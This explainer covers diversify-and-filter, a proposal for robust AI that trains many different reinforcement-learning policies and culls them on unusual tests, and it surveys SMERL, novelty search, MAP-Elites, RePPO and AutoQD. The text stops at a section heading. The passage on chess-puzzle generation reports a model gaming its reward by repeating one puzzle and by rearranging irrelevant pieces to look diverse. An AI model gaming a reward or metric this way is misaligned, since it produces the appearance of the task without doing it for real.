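# Training many different solutions and culling them on unusual tests as a route to robust AI

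## The proposal to diversify and then cull

Diversify-and-filter is a proposed way to build AI systems that keep working in situations their makers did not foresee. A developer finds many different solutions to one task, runs unusual tests on them that were not used in training, and discards the ones that fail. The idea draws on biological evolution. It is part of robustness research, which studies why machine learning systems that do well in training fail elsewhere.

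In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use an example like the following to explain a weakness of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Two people cross the same forest every day. One knows only the shortest path, while the other has explored more and knows several, including some slow ones. On an ordinary day both get across, and an observer who recorded only arrivals could not tell them apart. If a tree falls across the shortest path, the first person is stuck, but the second can take another path.

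In that field, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes, and the reward is a number that scores what happens after each action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets while it learns and how often it meets each one. If no tree ever fell during training, a fallen tree is out-of-distribution because it differs in kind or degree from the training situations, whereas a slightly windier day would be another sample of them.

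Training alone often cannot decide between solutions that will later behave differently. If the reward counts only arrivals, the river path and the hill path earn the same score. If it also counts minutes, training will favour the shorter one, for a reason unrelated to where trees fall. Underspecification is the condition in which many solutions fit the training task equally well but behave differently elsewhere (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). For most developers it is a nuisance, but the proposal treats it as useful because a task with many solutions gives a developer many to choose from.

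### Risk and uncertainty

The argument for choosing among diverse solutions by culling comes from Joel Lehman, Elliot Meyerson, Tarek El-Gaaly, Kenneth Stanley and Tarin Ziyaee. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (January 2025), they claimed that machine learning largely ignores one facet of intelligence, robustness to a future that differs in kind from the past. By robustness they mean that an agent succeeds in situations nobody could foresee, or at least fails gracefully.

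The "Knightian" in their title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where one can know or estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes because nobody can foresee them all. John Maynard Keynes drew much the same distinction. In *Radical Uncertainty*, a policy note on the subject, John Kay quotes Keynes's examples of roulette, which is not uncertain in this sense, and the price of copper twenty years ahead, which is. Lehman and colleagues borrow a harder case from Kay and his co-author Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have stated the probability that someone would invent it, because doing so would have required already having thought of the wheel.

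Most of what machine learning researchers call uncertainty is risk by this standard. A Bayesian method assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and revises them as evidence comes in, so it needs the set before it can begin. *Online discrete optimization in social networks in the presence of Knightian uncertainty* (2013) contrasts a Knightian agent, which events can catch off guard, with an ideal Bayesian agent, which has a belief and a value ready for every contingency and so is never really surprised.

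Many economists think the distinction is meaningless. Milton Friedman wrote that he did not believe it valid: "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." Kay traces the reasoning to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Someone whose choices do not fit a consistent set of personal probabilities will accept a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Kay answers that rational people refuse most bets, especially when the person offering one may know more than they do, so the betting argument does not apply to them.

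Lehman and colleagues argue that if every uncertainty is a probability, then an agent that meets something new is at fault for not having thought of it, even if the calculation was impossible. Machine learning rests on the same assumption, except that the fault lies with the experimenter, who should have included the right situations in the training. Lehman and colleagues think this asks too much. A caveman has no basis for estimating the year in which someone will invent the graphics processor. A neural network will output a probability for any input, but there is no theoretical guarantee that the number will be sensible when the input is far from the training data. In their example, a forager finds an unknown mushroom that combines features of edible kinds. A sensible forager would leave it alone, but a network that interpolates between known mushrooms may well classify it as food.

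The paper suggests that people can prepare for problems nobody can foresee, and gives the example of an aeroplane that carries more fuel than the trip requires. The extra weight is a small disadvantage on ordinary days, but the fuel helps in many kinds of trouble that no one has listed.

Friedman could keep his position here, since a planner who assigns a probability to everything would also carry spare fuel if he gave a modest probability to delays of unknown cause. The example therefore shows that some policies are less fragile than others, which Friedman need not deny, but it does not show that some events cannot be given a probability. The proposal can still be sound if Friedman is right. A developer needs to know whether the probabilities available at training time are good enough to train on, and can think they are often poor without thinking they are meaningless.

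Lehman and colleagues also suspect that mathematics may never capture unknown unknowns properly, but others have been more hopeful. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models an agent whose list of known states grows as it encounters new ones. The paper proves a bound on the agent's regret (how far it falls short of the best possible performance while learning) that is competitive with bounds for agents that face no such surprises. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) has the agent plan for the worst environment in a given set, and demonstrates this on simple repeated choices with no changing state. Both approaches make part of the problem tractable, but the worst-case approach still needs someone to specify the set of environments, which will leave out any that person fails to imagine.

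### Two strategies for an open world

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach anticipate-and-train. Developers collect the situations they can foresee, add variations such as random changes to a simulator, and train a single policy on all of them. They then deploy it and hope it generalises to situations they did not foresee. When somebody finds a failure, the developers add it to the collection and train again.

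The authors consider this practical and useful, but object that it leaves the hard part to the experimenter's imagination, as do cleverer versions. In meta-learning, for example, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, but a researcher still decides what family the tasks come from. The authors also argue that optimising hard against an incomplete picture of the world may make a policy more brittle outside that picture, because it rewards the policy for relying on it. They compare this to the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, when, in their account, financiers optimised against models in which risky loans would not all default together.

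Diversify-and-filter means keeping many different solutions and discarding those that fail on problems that arise later. The authors say that evolution, science and market competition largely work this way. They describe an organism's way of living, like a scientific theory, as a bet on the future, and a bad bet loses whether or not anybody has worked out the odds. The order matters a good deal because nobody can have fitted the solutions to problems that arose after them.

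They credit evolution's robustness to four factors that work together. The first is persistence, which acts as the filter. A lineage either continues or ends, and its failures count no matter how late they occur. In practice, reinforcement learning usually has a time horizon beyond which failures barely count. The standard objective multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is below 1. With γ at 0.99, a disaster a thousand steps away gets about 1/23,000 of the weight it would get now, so training almost ignores it.

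The second factor is diversity. Life keeps producing different ways of surviving, so many are being tried at any time. The third is that organisms are part of one another's surroundings, so an adaptation in one species changes the conditions others face, as tall trees did for the ancestors of giraffes. The last factor is an open-ended search space. Mutation and selection can alter any part of an organism, including how it learns. When a developer fixes the network design and training algorithm, the search can't change either, so more training will not fix a problem in them.

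The paper offers this explanation after the fact, supporting it with examples of hardy organisms but not measuring how much each factor contributes. It also briefly acknowledges that the filter removes candidates that were merely unlucky as well as bad ones. Those losses matter more for a developer with a few dozen policies than for evolution acting on vast numbers of bacteria.

Lehman and colleagues, some of whom have spent careers on evolutionary algorithms, explicitly decline to recommend that AI developers use these methods as they stand. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of solutions, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat. Most search for the best answer to a fixed problem, and every member of the population competes with every other. The descendants of an early leader soon crowd out the rest, and the population converges on variants of one solution.

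Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe what such algorithms lack. They treat evolution as two processes, one that optimises for fitness and one that searches for novelty. In nature, a lineage can escape competition by founding a new niche. Quality-diversity search looks for solutions that behave differently from one another and are each good of their kind. It imitates natural niches by making candidates compete only within their own niche, so that an unusual but mediocre candidate has time to improve. Hamidi and Deacon do not rank novelty above optimisation, and they expect directed search to do well where an agent has an accurate model of its world and can easily check an answer.

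They also give a good example of how variety can help. The immune system recombines stretches of DNA semi-randomly and then selects among the results, so it can already have a way to recognise a substance that neither the individual nor any of its ancestors has ever met.

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made parts of this case earlier. Dietterich observed that the optimum of a mathematical problem often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, where the model behind the constraints is most likely to be wrong. Natural selection, by contrast, leaves behind organisms that survived real threats, whether or not their internal models were accurate. He compared a diverse population to an investor's portfolio and noted that single organisms also contain redundancy, since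 many have several metabolic pathways for making a critical molecule. He also quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, on why people, like the second forest walker, are less brittle than programs: "We usually know several different ways to do something." But Dietterich advised keeping the portfolio, which culling would shrink.

### The recipe

Lehman and colleagues suggest that a developer could start by using a method that seeks diversity to find many solutions to ordinary, "business-as-usual" training environments. They name SMERL, a method by Kumar and colleagues that rewards an agent for behaving in recognisably different ways so long as it still does the task nearly as well as possible. The developer would then cull those solutions repeatedly on outlier tests written by people or generated by language models.

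The paper proposes this method but reports no experiment on it. It describes the method in one sentence and doesn't specify how many solutions to start with, how unusual the tests should be, or what counts as failing.

A candidate is one member of the set of solutions. An outlier test is a test case unlike the training situations. Culling means discarding candidates based on their results on these tests, without adjusting the survivors to the tests. Training on the tests would be anticipate-and-train again, as the authors remark about training on scenarios imagined by a language model. For example, a policy trained on a hundred strange forests may learn little beyond those forests. If a policy gets through them without that training, it succeeds because of something it already had, which the developer hopes will also help in the next forest.

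Compared with the four factors, the recipe is a limited imitation of evolution, with diverse bets and a filter. People and language models supply the novel situations that organisms create for one another in evolution, so the tests still depend on what somebody anticipates, even if the training does not. The search can revise only what the chosen network and algorithm leave open. The filter runs for only as many rounds as the developer will pay for, whereas evolution has filtered organisms over geological time. The paper mentions a closer imitation, in which many agents keep setting one another new challenges, but that is a much larger undertaking than testing a set of finished policies.

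### Three uses of a set, and three questions

A developer can use a set of different solutions in more than one way, and evidence for one use may have little bearing on another.

The agent can try the candidates out in the new situation. In Kumar and colleagues' method, each policy gets one attempt when the world changes, and the agent keeps whichever earned the most reward. This suits a simulated robot that can fall over and start again, but it suits a car on an icy bridge much less well, because the first bad attempt may wreck the car. The method also requires a score that the agent can read immediately.

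Lehman and colleagues propose using the set of solutions earlier, before deployment. The developer culls the set with tests and deploys what is left. The deployed solution then has to handle the new situation with no practice on it and no alternative to fall back on.

A third possibility is to deploy several candidates at once. *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), the slides from another talk that year, includes among its examples IBM's question-answering system Watson, which combined more than a hundred techniques for reading a question and weighing possible answers. A living population also contains many variants, but its members face the world separately. Lehman and colleagues warn that when a company deploys many copies of one policy, a single rare condition can defeat all of them on the same day. A varied fleet would be less likely to fail all at once, but some of its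 cars would still fail and could harm their passengers, even though a species can absorb losses of this kind.

These uses rest on different facts about the candidates, which three questions separate.

- Coverage: does the set contain at least one candidate that works in the new situation?
- Adaptation: do a few trials in the new situation suffice to pick a candidate that works there?
- Carry-over: do candidates that survive one outlier test also do better on later, unrelated ones?

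Trying candidates out requires coverage and adaptation. Deploying several at once requires coverage and a way to combine their answers or tolerate the members that fail. Culling before deployment requires carry-over, which coverage and adaptation cannot replace. Coverage means only that a good candidate is somewhere in the set, so the developer still has to identify it. Adaptation would identify it, but only through trials in a situation that has not happened yet. The developer has only the results of earlier tests, and those help only if they predict something about later ones.

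To illustrate this dependence with invented numbers, suppose that twenty of a hundred candidates would cope with a future situation B, and that ten of the hundred survive a cull on an outlier test A. If passing A is unrelated to coping with B, an average of two of the ten survivors will cope with B, the same one in five as before. There is also a nearly one in ten chance that the cull removes all twenty candidates that would have coped. If instead six of the ten survivors cope with B, the cull has tripled the proportion that do. Carry-over means that P(copes with B | passed A) is greater than P(copes with B), for a B that nobody had in mind when choosing A.

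Culling on an outlier test can select for robustness or for luck, depending on why the survivors passed. Suppose the test is a tree across the short path, and two candidates pass with identical results. One always walks along the river, where no tree fell. The other turns back when its way is blocked and looks for an opening. When the river floods, the first candidate drowns, while the second has a fair chance of surviving. If the cull keeps mostly candidates like the first, it has selected for luck.

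Lehman and colleagues rely on carry-over without naming it when they say that diversify-and-filter implicitly depends on the Lindy effect, the tendency of an adaptable solution that has already lasted a long time to last longer than an untested one. This is at least plausible for lineages that have survived many different crises. A policy that has passed a dozen tests in an afternoon has a much shorter record, and experiments are needed to find out whether such a short record predicts anything.

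## How to find many different solutions to one task

The simplest way to get candidates for diversify-and-filter is to train the same system many times from different random starting points, but this can produce near-copies. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) separately trained 32 policies to run in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, and estimated that the collection contained 1.04 distinct behaviours. Training had pushed each policy towards whatever earned the most reward, and all 32 ended up with much the same gait. Developers who want variety usually have to design the training to produce it.

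### SMERL

Lehman and colleagues suggest SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning) for this step. Kumar and colleagues designed it to learn several policies in one neural network. The network receives the current state s, which describes the agent and its surroundings, and an extra input z, called a latent variable. In their experiments, z is a label, such as a number from 1 to 5. The choice of action depends on both inputs, written π(a|s,z), so each label has its own policy.

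Nothing so far makes the five policies differ. Kumar and colleagues therefore train a second network, the discriminator, which takes a state and outputs q(z|s), its estimate of the probability that the policy with label z was the one that visited it. If policy 3 always crosses the forest by the river, the discriminator learns to give label 3 a high probability at riverside states. Training then repeats a loop:

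1. Draw a label z at random, each equally likely, and keep it for a whole episode (one attempt at the task).
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits and the reward it earns.
3. For every visited state, compute a diversity bonus, log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label.
4. Add up the episode's reward. If the total R is within ε of the best known return R*, add the bonus to the reward at each step. Otherwise leave the reward as it is.
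5. Adjust the policy to earn more of the combined reward, and adjust the discriminator to identify the label better.

The reward for one step is therefore

r + α · 1[R ≥ R* − ε] · (log q(z|s) − log p(z)),

where r is the ordinary task reward, α sets the weight of the bonus, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. To get R*, Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary agent on the same task and record its return.

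Suppose the best known return is 100, ε is 10, and there are five labels, so p(z) is 0.2. Policy 3 crosses by the river and gets a return of 92, which is above the threshold of 90. At a riverside state the discriminator gives label 3 a probability of 0.8, so the bonus is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39. With α at 10, the value Kumar and colleagues used for their robots, this adds 13.9 to the reward for that step. At the forest entrance, where every policy starts, the discriminator can do no better than 0.2, so the bonus is zero. If policy 3 strays onto another policy's usual path and the probability falls to 0.05, the bonus becomes a penalty of −1.39 before scaling by α. Now suppose policy 3 takes a detour past a waterfall, where no other policy goes. This makes it easy to recognise, but its return drops to 87. It then gets no bonus for the entire episode, only the task reward, which pushes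 the policy back towards a shorter path.

With five labels, the bonus can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 per step before weighting, which it reaches when the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 1. At a weight of 10, the bonus can easily exceed the task reward, so a policy well above the threshold gains by giving up return to become more recognisable. ε is roughly how much return a developer will give up for variety. Kumar and colleagues set it at a tenth of the ordinary agent's return. They chose this value and the value of α by testing a few trained sets of policies on an obstacle of one height. They didn't train the policies on the obstacle, but they did use one foreseen change to decide how much variety to allow.

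The threshold is also less strict than it looks in the formula, because a policy that falls below it loses only the bonus. In one set of five policies that Kumar and colleagues trained on HalfCheetah, scores on the unchanged task ranged from −72 to −133, where nearer zero is better. A tenth of the best score is about 7 points, so the worst policy, 61 points behind, was far outside the intended margin.

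### What the guarantee covers

Kumar and colleagues derive SMERL from a goal that nobody could pursue directly. They want the set of policies Π that achieves

max over Π of [ min over M′ of ( max over π in Π of R_M′(π) ) ],

where M′ ranges over the changed environments the agent might face and R_M′(π) is the return of policy π in M′. It is easiest to read from the inside out. For each changed environment, take the return of the best policy in the set, then find the environment where even the best policy does worst, and choose the set that makes this worst case as good as possible. This is coverage, in its most demanding form. A developer cannot compute it without a list of the changed environments, and the point of the exercise is that no such list exists.

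They get round this by proving that, for one class of changed environments, the developer can work entirely in the training environment M. They call this class the robustness set. A changed environment M′ belongs to it if the best policy for M′ meets two conditions:

- used in training, it would earn at most ε less than the best training policy, or R_M(π*_M) − R_M(π*_M′) ≤ ε;
- it produces the same trajectories in M and M′, meaning the same sequences of states and actions with the same probabilities.

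The fallen tree example fits. The best response is to take the river path, which takes a few minutes longer on an ordinary day. Anyone who takes it never meets the tree, so their walk is the same whether or not the tree has fallen.

Because of the limit on lost return, the best policy for any environment in the robustness set is also near-optimal in training. Every near-optimal policy is also the best one for some environment in the set, such as a forest that is unchanged except for a heavy fine on every step off that policy's route. Preparing for the whole set therefore means learning every near-optimal policy, and a developer can look for those while training only in M. Kumar and colleagues show that a set of policies achieves this if it maximizes the mutual information I(τ; z) while every policy stays within ε of the best. Mutual information measures how much a trajectory τ reveals about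 the label z, and is high when each label has its own route. The discriminator's bonus is a computable substitute that scores single states instead of whole trajectories.

Much of this result comes from the definition. Kumar and colleagues defined the robustness set so that the right response to any change in it is near-optimal in training. They acknowledge that changes in some real settings will fall outside the set. They expect a change to fall inside it when the change is local and another solution is nearly as good, for example when a few new obstacles appear in a robot's workspace.

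The limit on lost return prevents SMERL from preparing for situations where the right response would score badly in training. If a flood covers every path, a walker should wait a day. But waiting on an ordinary day earns almost no return, so SMERL withholds the bonus and training removes the habit. The aeroplane with spare fuel qualifies only if the extra weight lowers the return on a normal flight by less than ε. A developer could raise ε, but that also lets in poor policies, and with only a handful of labels, each one takes the place of a good policy. Some policies outside the margin may still be useful. The HalfCheetah policy that scored −133 in training coped better than the other four with one of the stronger pushes Kumar and colleagues later gave the robot, although this result comes from a single trained set of policies.

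The condition on trajectories probably excludes even more. A walker who meets the fallen tree, turns back and looks for an opening follows a different route than in training, so an environment in which this is the best response isn't in the robustness set. The guarantee covers candidates that avoid trouble because they habitually go somewhere else, but not those that notice trouble and respond to it, which are the ones a developer would most like to have left after a cull. A change that affects every path, such as ice throughout the forest, alters every walker's trajectory and so falls outside the set too. Kumar and colleagues say that small versions of their test changes satisfy the definition, but a push on a robot's joint will disturb almost any gait a little, so for pushes this can be only approximately true.

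The proof also assumes at least as many labels as there are near-optimal policies. A forest with ten forks, each with two almost equal branches, has 2^10, or 1,024, good routes, while the experiments use five or six labels. When there are too few labels, a developer has to decide which routes should get one. Kumar and colleagues note that this requires a measure of how far apart two trajectories are. SMERL has no such measure, so once the discriminator can distinguish two policies with certainty, they earn the full bonus whether their paths are ten metres or ten kilometres apart.

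### Distances, novelty and grids

DOMiNO, which Tom Zahavy and colleagues published in 2022, measures the distance between policies' state occupancies. A policy's occupancy is the share of its time that it spends in each state, usually with earlier steps counting for more. Suppose a forest has three regions, the river, the ridge and the road. One policy divides its time among them as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, another as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a third as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The straight-line distance is 0.14 between the first and second policies and 0.99 between the first and third, so the first and third make a more diverse set. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) describes DOMiNO as a constrained problem that pushes the occupancies apart while requiring every policy to stay near-optimal.

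DOMiNO's requirement is similar to SMERL's, so it will also drop the walker who waits a day. Both methods require the developer to fix the number of policies in advance, and Hedayatian and Nikolaidis report that they tend to scale poorly as that number grows.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who later helped to write the diversify-and-filter proposal, took a more radical approach in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). Their novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that ignores the task reward altogether. It describes each candidate's behaviour with a few numbers, such as the place where a walker ends up, and compares them with the behaviours of other current candidates and a stored record of earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours,

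novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i),

where μ_1 to μ_k are the k most similar behaviours. With k at 3, a walker who ends up 2, 3 and 4 kilometres from the three nearest recorded end points scores 3. A walker whose nearest end points are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 kilometres away scores 0.2. The algorithm copies and varies the first walker, even if that walker has wandered away from the far side of the forest.

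Novelty search can work better than rewarding progress when progress is misleading. For example, a valley might run almost to the far edge of the forest and end in a cliff. A reward for getting closer to the edge leads every walker into the valley and keeps them there. Novelty search stops rewarding walkers for ending up in the valley once a few have done so, and the search moves on. It also has no margin ε that would exclude the walker who waits, but it has no reason to keep walkers who get across. A developer who used it for diversify-and-filter would probably have to discard most of the collection for failing the ordinary task before running any outlier tests.

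MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, is the best-known form of quality-diversity search. The developer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises how a candidate behaves, and divides the range of each number into intervals. This produces a grid whose cells are the niches. Each cell stores the best candidate found so far with that kind of behaviour. The algorithm copies a stored candidate, changes the copy slightly at random, runs it, and measures its return and descriptor. It then stores the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower return.

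For a two-legged robot, a common descriptor is the fraction of the time that each foot touches the ground. Suppose this range is divided into ten intervals for each foot, giving a grid of 100 cells. A new policy that limps, with its left foot down 32% of the time and its right foot 78%, belongs in the cell for 30–40% left and 70–80% right. It has a return of 455, so it replaces the policy already there, which has a return of 410. Policies compete only within a cell, so higher returns elsewhere in the grid don't matter. The next candidate walks more evenly and has a return of 700, but the algorithm discards it because its cell already holds a policy with a return of 880. Researchers often summarise a grid by its QD-score, the total return of all the stored policies, which the limping policy raised by 45.

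Because weak but unusual candidates are kept, a full grid contains many policies that hardly do the task. When Hedayatian and colleagues compared their method with several that keep such archives, they first removed every policy whose return was below 10% of the best known. For a four-legged robot called Ant they raised the threshold to 25%, because policies that stood still in various postures got enough reward for staying upright to pass.

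Grids also grow quickly as more feet are measured. One of the methods in that comparison used 50 intervals per foot on the two-legged robots, which makes 2,500 cells. Ant has four feet and would have needed 6.25 million cells at the same resolution, so Hedayatian and colleagues used 10 intervals per foot, which makes 10,000 cells. Large grids take a lot of computing resources when every cell holds a neural network.

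Their own method, RePPO, has no grid. It trains a small population together and makes similar policies repel one another. The objective is

S = Σ f_i − Σ √(f_i · f_j) · exp(−d_ij² / ℓ²),

where f_i is the return of policy i, d_ij is the distance between the descriptors of policies i and j, ℓ sets how close two policies must be to count as overlapping, and the second sum runs over all pairs. Take two policies with returns of 100 and 81. If they behave identically, the penalty is 90 and S is 91, which is less than the first policy would score alone. At a distance of ℓ the penalty falls to 33 and S rises to 148. At 2ℓ the penalty is under 2 and S is about 179.

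Hedayatian and colleagues prove that each policy can follow this objective by ordinary reinforcement learning on an adjusted reward. The adjusted reward is the task reward times a coefficient, plus a term that rewards the policy for moving away from similar ones. The exact coefficient can be negative. If three equally good policies behave just like a fourth, the fourth policy's coefficient is 1 − 3/2, or −0.5, so that policy is rewarded for getting worse at the task. In practice this made training unstable, so they fixed the coefficient at 1.

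More variety lowers the average return, by an amount that differs a lot from task to task. On HalfCheetah, RePPO raised the estimated number of distinct behaviours from 1.04 to 6.02, but the average return fell from 9,125 to 4,419. On a simulated humanoid, the number rose from 1.28 to 6.38, while the average return fell only from 6,744 to 6,130. On both robots, the return of RePPO's best policy stayed close to that of the best separately trained policy.

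### Who decides what counts as different

All these methods depend on someone's choice of what to compare. Suppose the state in SMERL includes the position of the walker's arms. Policies 3 and 4 could then both earn the full bonus by taking the usual path, one with its left arm raised and the other with its right. The discriminator would identify both without error and neither would lose any time, but both would get stuck when the tree falls.

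Hand-chosen descriptors prevent some of this, since a developer who measures only location gives no credit for raised arms. But then the developer has to know in advance which differences will matter, which takes much the same foresight that diversify-and-filter was meant to make unnecessary. For example, a developer who counts foot contacts can tell walking from hopping, but not whether a robot watches the ground ahead.

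AutoQD, the method of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, derives the descriptors from the policies' behaviour. It runs each policy and records the states visited and actions taken. It then passes every state-action pair through a fixed set of randomly chosen cosine functions and averages each function's outputs, which gives a long list of numbers for each policy. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two lists approximates a standard statistical distance between the policies' occupancies, and that the approximation improves with more data and more cosines. AutoQD finds the few directions in which the lists vary most and uses them as the axes of a grid. It recalculates these axes from time to time as the grid fills.

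On six simulated robot tasks, AutoQD's collections had higher QD-scores than collections built with hand-chosen descriptors, even when Hedayatian and Nikolaidis calculated the scores on the hand-chosen axes. But learned descriptors also have biases. On HalfCheetah, AutoQD found many different but slow ways of sliding forward with small joint movements. On another two-legged robot, Walker2d, it seemed to give too much weight to the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. The calculation also gives more weight to policies with high returns. This is sensible if the aim is a collection of good policies, but it discounts differences found mainly among policies that do badly in training, and the right response to a flood might be among those policies.

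A search can also exploit a weak measure of difference. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, for example, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that composes positions with a single, surprising winning move. When they rewarded only the quality of the puzzles, the reward rose almost to its maximum because the model kept producing the same good puzzle. A large enough bonus for unpredictable output stopped the repetition, but the model then filled the board with unlikely numbers of pieces.

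Feng and colleagues next gave credit only to puzzles whose board positions differed from those of earlier puzzles. They measured the difference by roughly how many pieces one would have to change to turn one position into the other. Training became stable, and by this measure the puzzles were diverse. But when the researchers looked at the puzzles, they found different-looking positions with the same tactics and solution, because the model had learned to rearrange pieces that didn't affect either.

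They responded by comparing solutions as well as positions, and combined this with a filter against predictable output. Training stayed stable over 5,000 steps and a large share of the puzzles passed every filter, though in longer runs the reward and the unpredictability of the output began to swing in opposite directions. The filter on solutions compares only the first move, so two puzzles built on the same idea could still pass if their solutions began with different moves. A puzzle's solution is also unusually easy to extract and compare, and it would be harder to write a check that compares why policies cross a forest safely.

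Hedayatian and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they applied RePPO to language models. They trained five versions of a small model to solve mathematics problems, with descriptors that recorded how much Python code a solution contained, how often it checked its own results, how much mathematical notation it used and how it was laid out. For one of the two models they tried, a simple classifier correctly identified which of the five had written a solution 82% of the time, compared with 41% for five separately trained versions and 20% by chance. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by about one percentage point. But as a group, the five solved no more problems than the separately trained versions, and the researchers concluded that the differences were mostly in presentation rather than strategy. A developer who used the five as candidates for a cull would therefore have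 gained little variety except in style.

A descriptor that happens to match something important can do much better. In the video game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the policies that Hedayatian and colleagues had trained separately all patrolled near the sea floor. Including depth among RePPO's descriptors pushed some policies upwards, and in four of five runs the best policy worked just below the surface, where it outscored all the separately trained ones. They could not have known from the method beforehand that depth would matter.

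All these methods measure behaviour only in the training environment, a problem that a better descriptor of the same kind would not solve. Two policies that act identically in every training state, but would do different things at a fallen tree, have the same occupancy and the same descriptor. SMERL gives no bonus for the difference. MAP-Elites puts both in one cell and deletes whichever has the lower return, even if that is the one that would look for an opening. Similarly, the figure of 1.04 for the variety of the 32 HalfCheetah policies describes how they place their feet in ordinary running. Because of underspecification, they could still respond quite differently to something new. Methods that train classifiers to disagree on unfamiliar inputs target such hidden differences directly.

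*Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for differences inside the policies as well as in their behaviour. The method switches off different units in different policy networks and gives each network its own critic, a second network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. It trains each critic on a matching memory of past experience. A new policy can enter the collection because it behaves differently, a different share of its network is switched off, its critic's estimates have a different pattern, or it scores better than its nearest neighbour. Two policies with the same gait can therefore both stay in the collection if they differ internally.

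This is a reasonable way to keep hidden differences, but the internal measures are crude. The structural distance between two networks is the difference in the proportion of connections removed, so two networks that have lost the same proportion in completely different places count as identical. Critics are compared by a histogram of their estimates, which records how many were high or low but not which situations they were for. A critic that gives low estimates near ice and one that gives low estimates near water could have the same histogram. Solutions that differ internally may also respond to a surprise in the same way.

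### Diversity, quality and robustness

These papers often justify diversity by its value when conditions change, but not all of them test that value. Kumar and colleagues test it by adding obstacles, pushes and failed motors after training, then measuring the return of the policy the agent picks from its trials. This measurement is evidence on both adaptation and coverage.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis mostly measure diversity and quality, but on one task, a two-legged walker, they also change the friction of the ground or the mass of the robot. They report how well each collection's best policy then performs, and how many policies still earn at least 70% or 90% of the highest return that any method's policies achieved before the change. Both results are relevant to coverage. The main experiments on RePPO measure return and variety only in the training environments, and Hedayatian and colleagues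 mention adaptation to changing conditions only as a possible use. Zuo and colleagues report QD-score, the best return and the share of cells filled. They also test whether a fixed collection can supply a suitable policy when the required behaviour changes, which is a change in what the user wants rather than in the environment.

In quality-diversity research, "coverage" usually means the share of behaviour cells that contain a policy. High coverage doesn't guarantee that any of the policies will work in a new situation. For example, a collection can fill every cell of a foot-contact grid and still have no policy that works on ice.

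To test whether culling policies in one changed environment improves results in another, researchers would have to discard the policies that fail in the first and compare the remaining ones with the original set in the second. Kumar and colleagues' procedure does not test this, because the agent picks a policy and is scored on it in the same changed environment.

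## How candidates are culled and what the culling can show

Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates, each with an independent 10% chance of being robust. The chance that all 20 are fragile is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one is robust is about 88%. But a developer who picked one at random would still have only a 10% chance of getting a robust one.

Suppose also that robust candidates pass an outlier test 90% of the time and fragile ones 20% of the time. On average, 1.8 of the two robust candidates and 3.6 of the 18 fragile ones will pass, so a third of the survivors are robust. The odds that a candidate is robust start at 1 to 9, and each pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

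| Tests passed | Robust survivors (average) | Fragile survivors (average) | Chance that a survivor is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.72 | 69% |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.14 | 91% |

The last two rows assume that the tests are independent, so a fragile candidate that passed one test is no more likely than any other fragile candidate to pass the next. If the second and third tests repeat the first, the same candidates pass every time and the probability stays at 33%. Most pairs of tests will be in between. For example, if the fragile survivors of the first test pass the second 40% of the time instead of 20%, a candidate that passes both has a 53% probability of being robust.

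Every extra test also removes some good candidates. The chance that the set still contains a robust one falls from 88% before testing to 78% after three tests and 51% after ten. There is a 19% chance that no candidate survives the first three tests, in which case the developer has to train more candidates or lower the passing standard.

All this assumes that success on the tests carries over to later situations, because it treats robustness as a single property that helps on every test and in whatever comes later. The 91% is what culling could achieve if such a property exists, and it is not evidence that the property exists.

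### Candidates that fail together

The 88% also assumes that the candidates are independent. If the 20 are four groups of five copies, the chance of at least one robust candidate is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. If all 20 are copies of one another, it is 10%. The 32 HalfCheetah policies that shared roughly one gait may be close to this last case.

Even candidates that look different can share a weakness, because they usually have the same network design, training algorithm and task. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's method produces a robust candidate a fifth of the time, and a 50% chance that it never does. Each candidate then has a 10% chance of being robust, but the chance that a set of 20 contains at least one robust candidate is only 49%. Training a thousand candidates would raise this to just 50%, because the method may be one that never produces a robust candidate. The developer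 would do better to vary the method.

### Why the best score is too high

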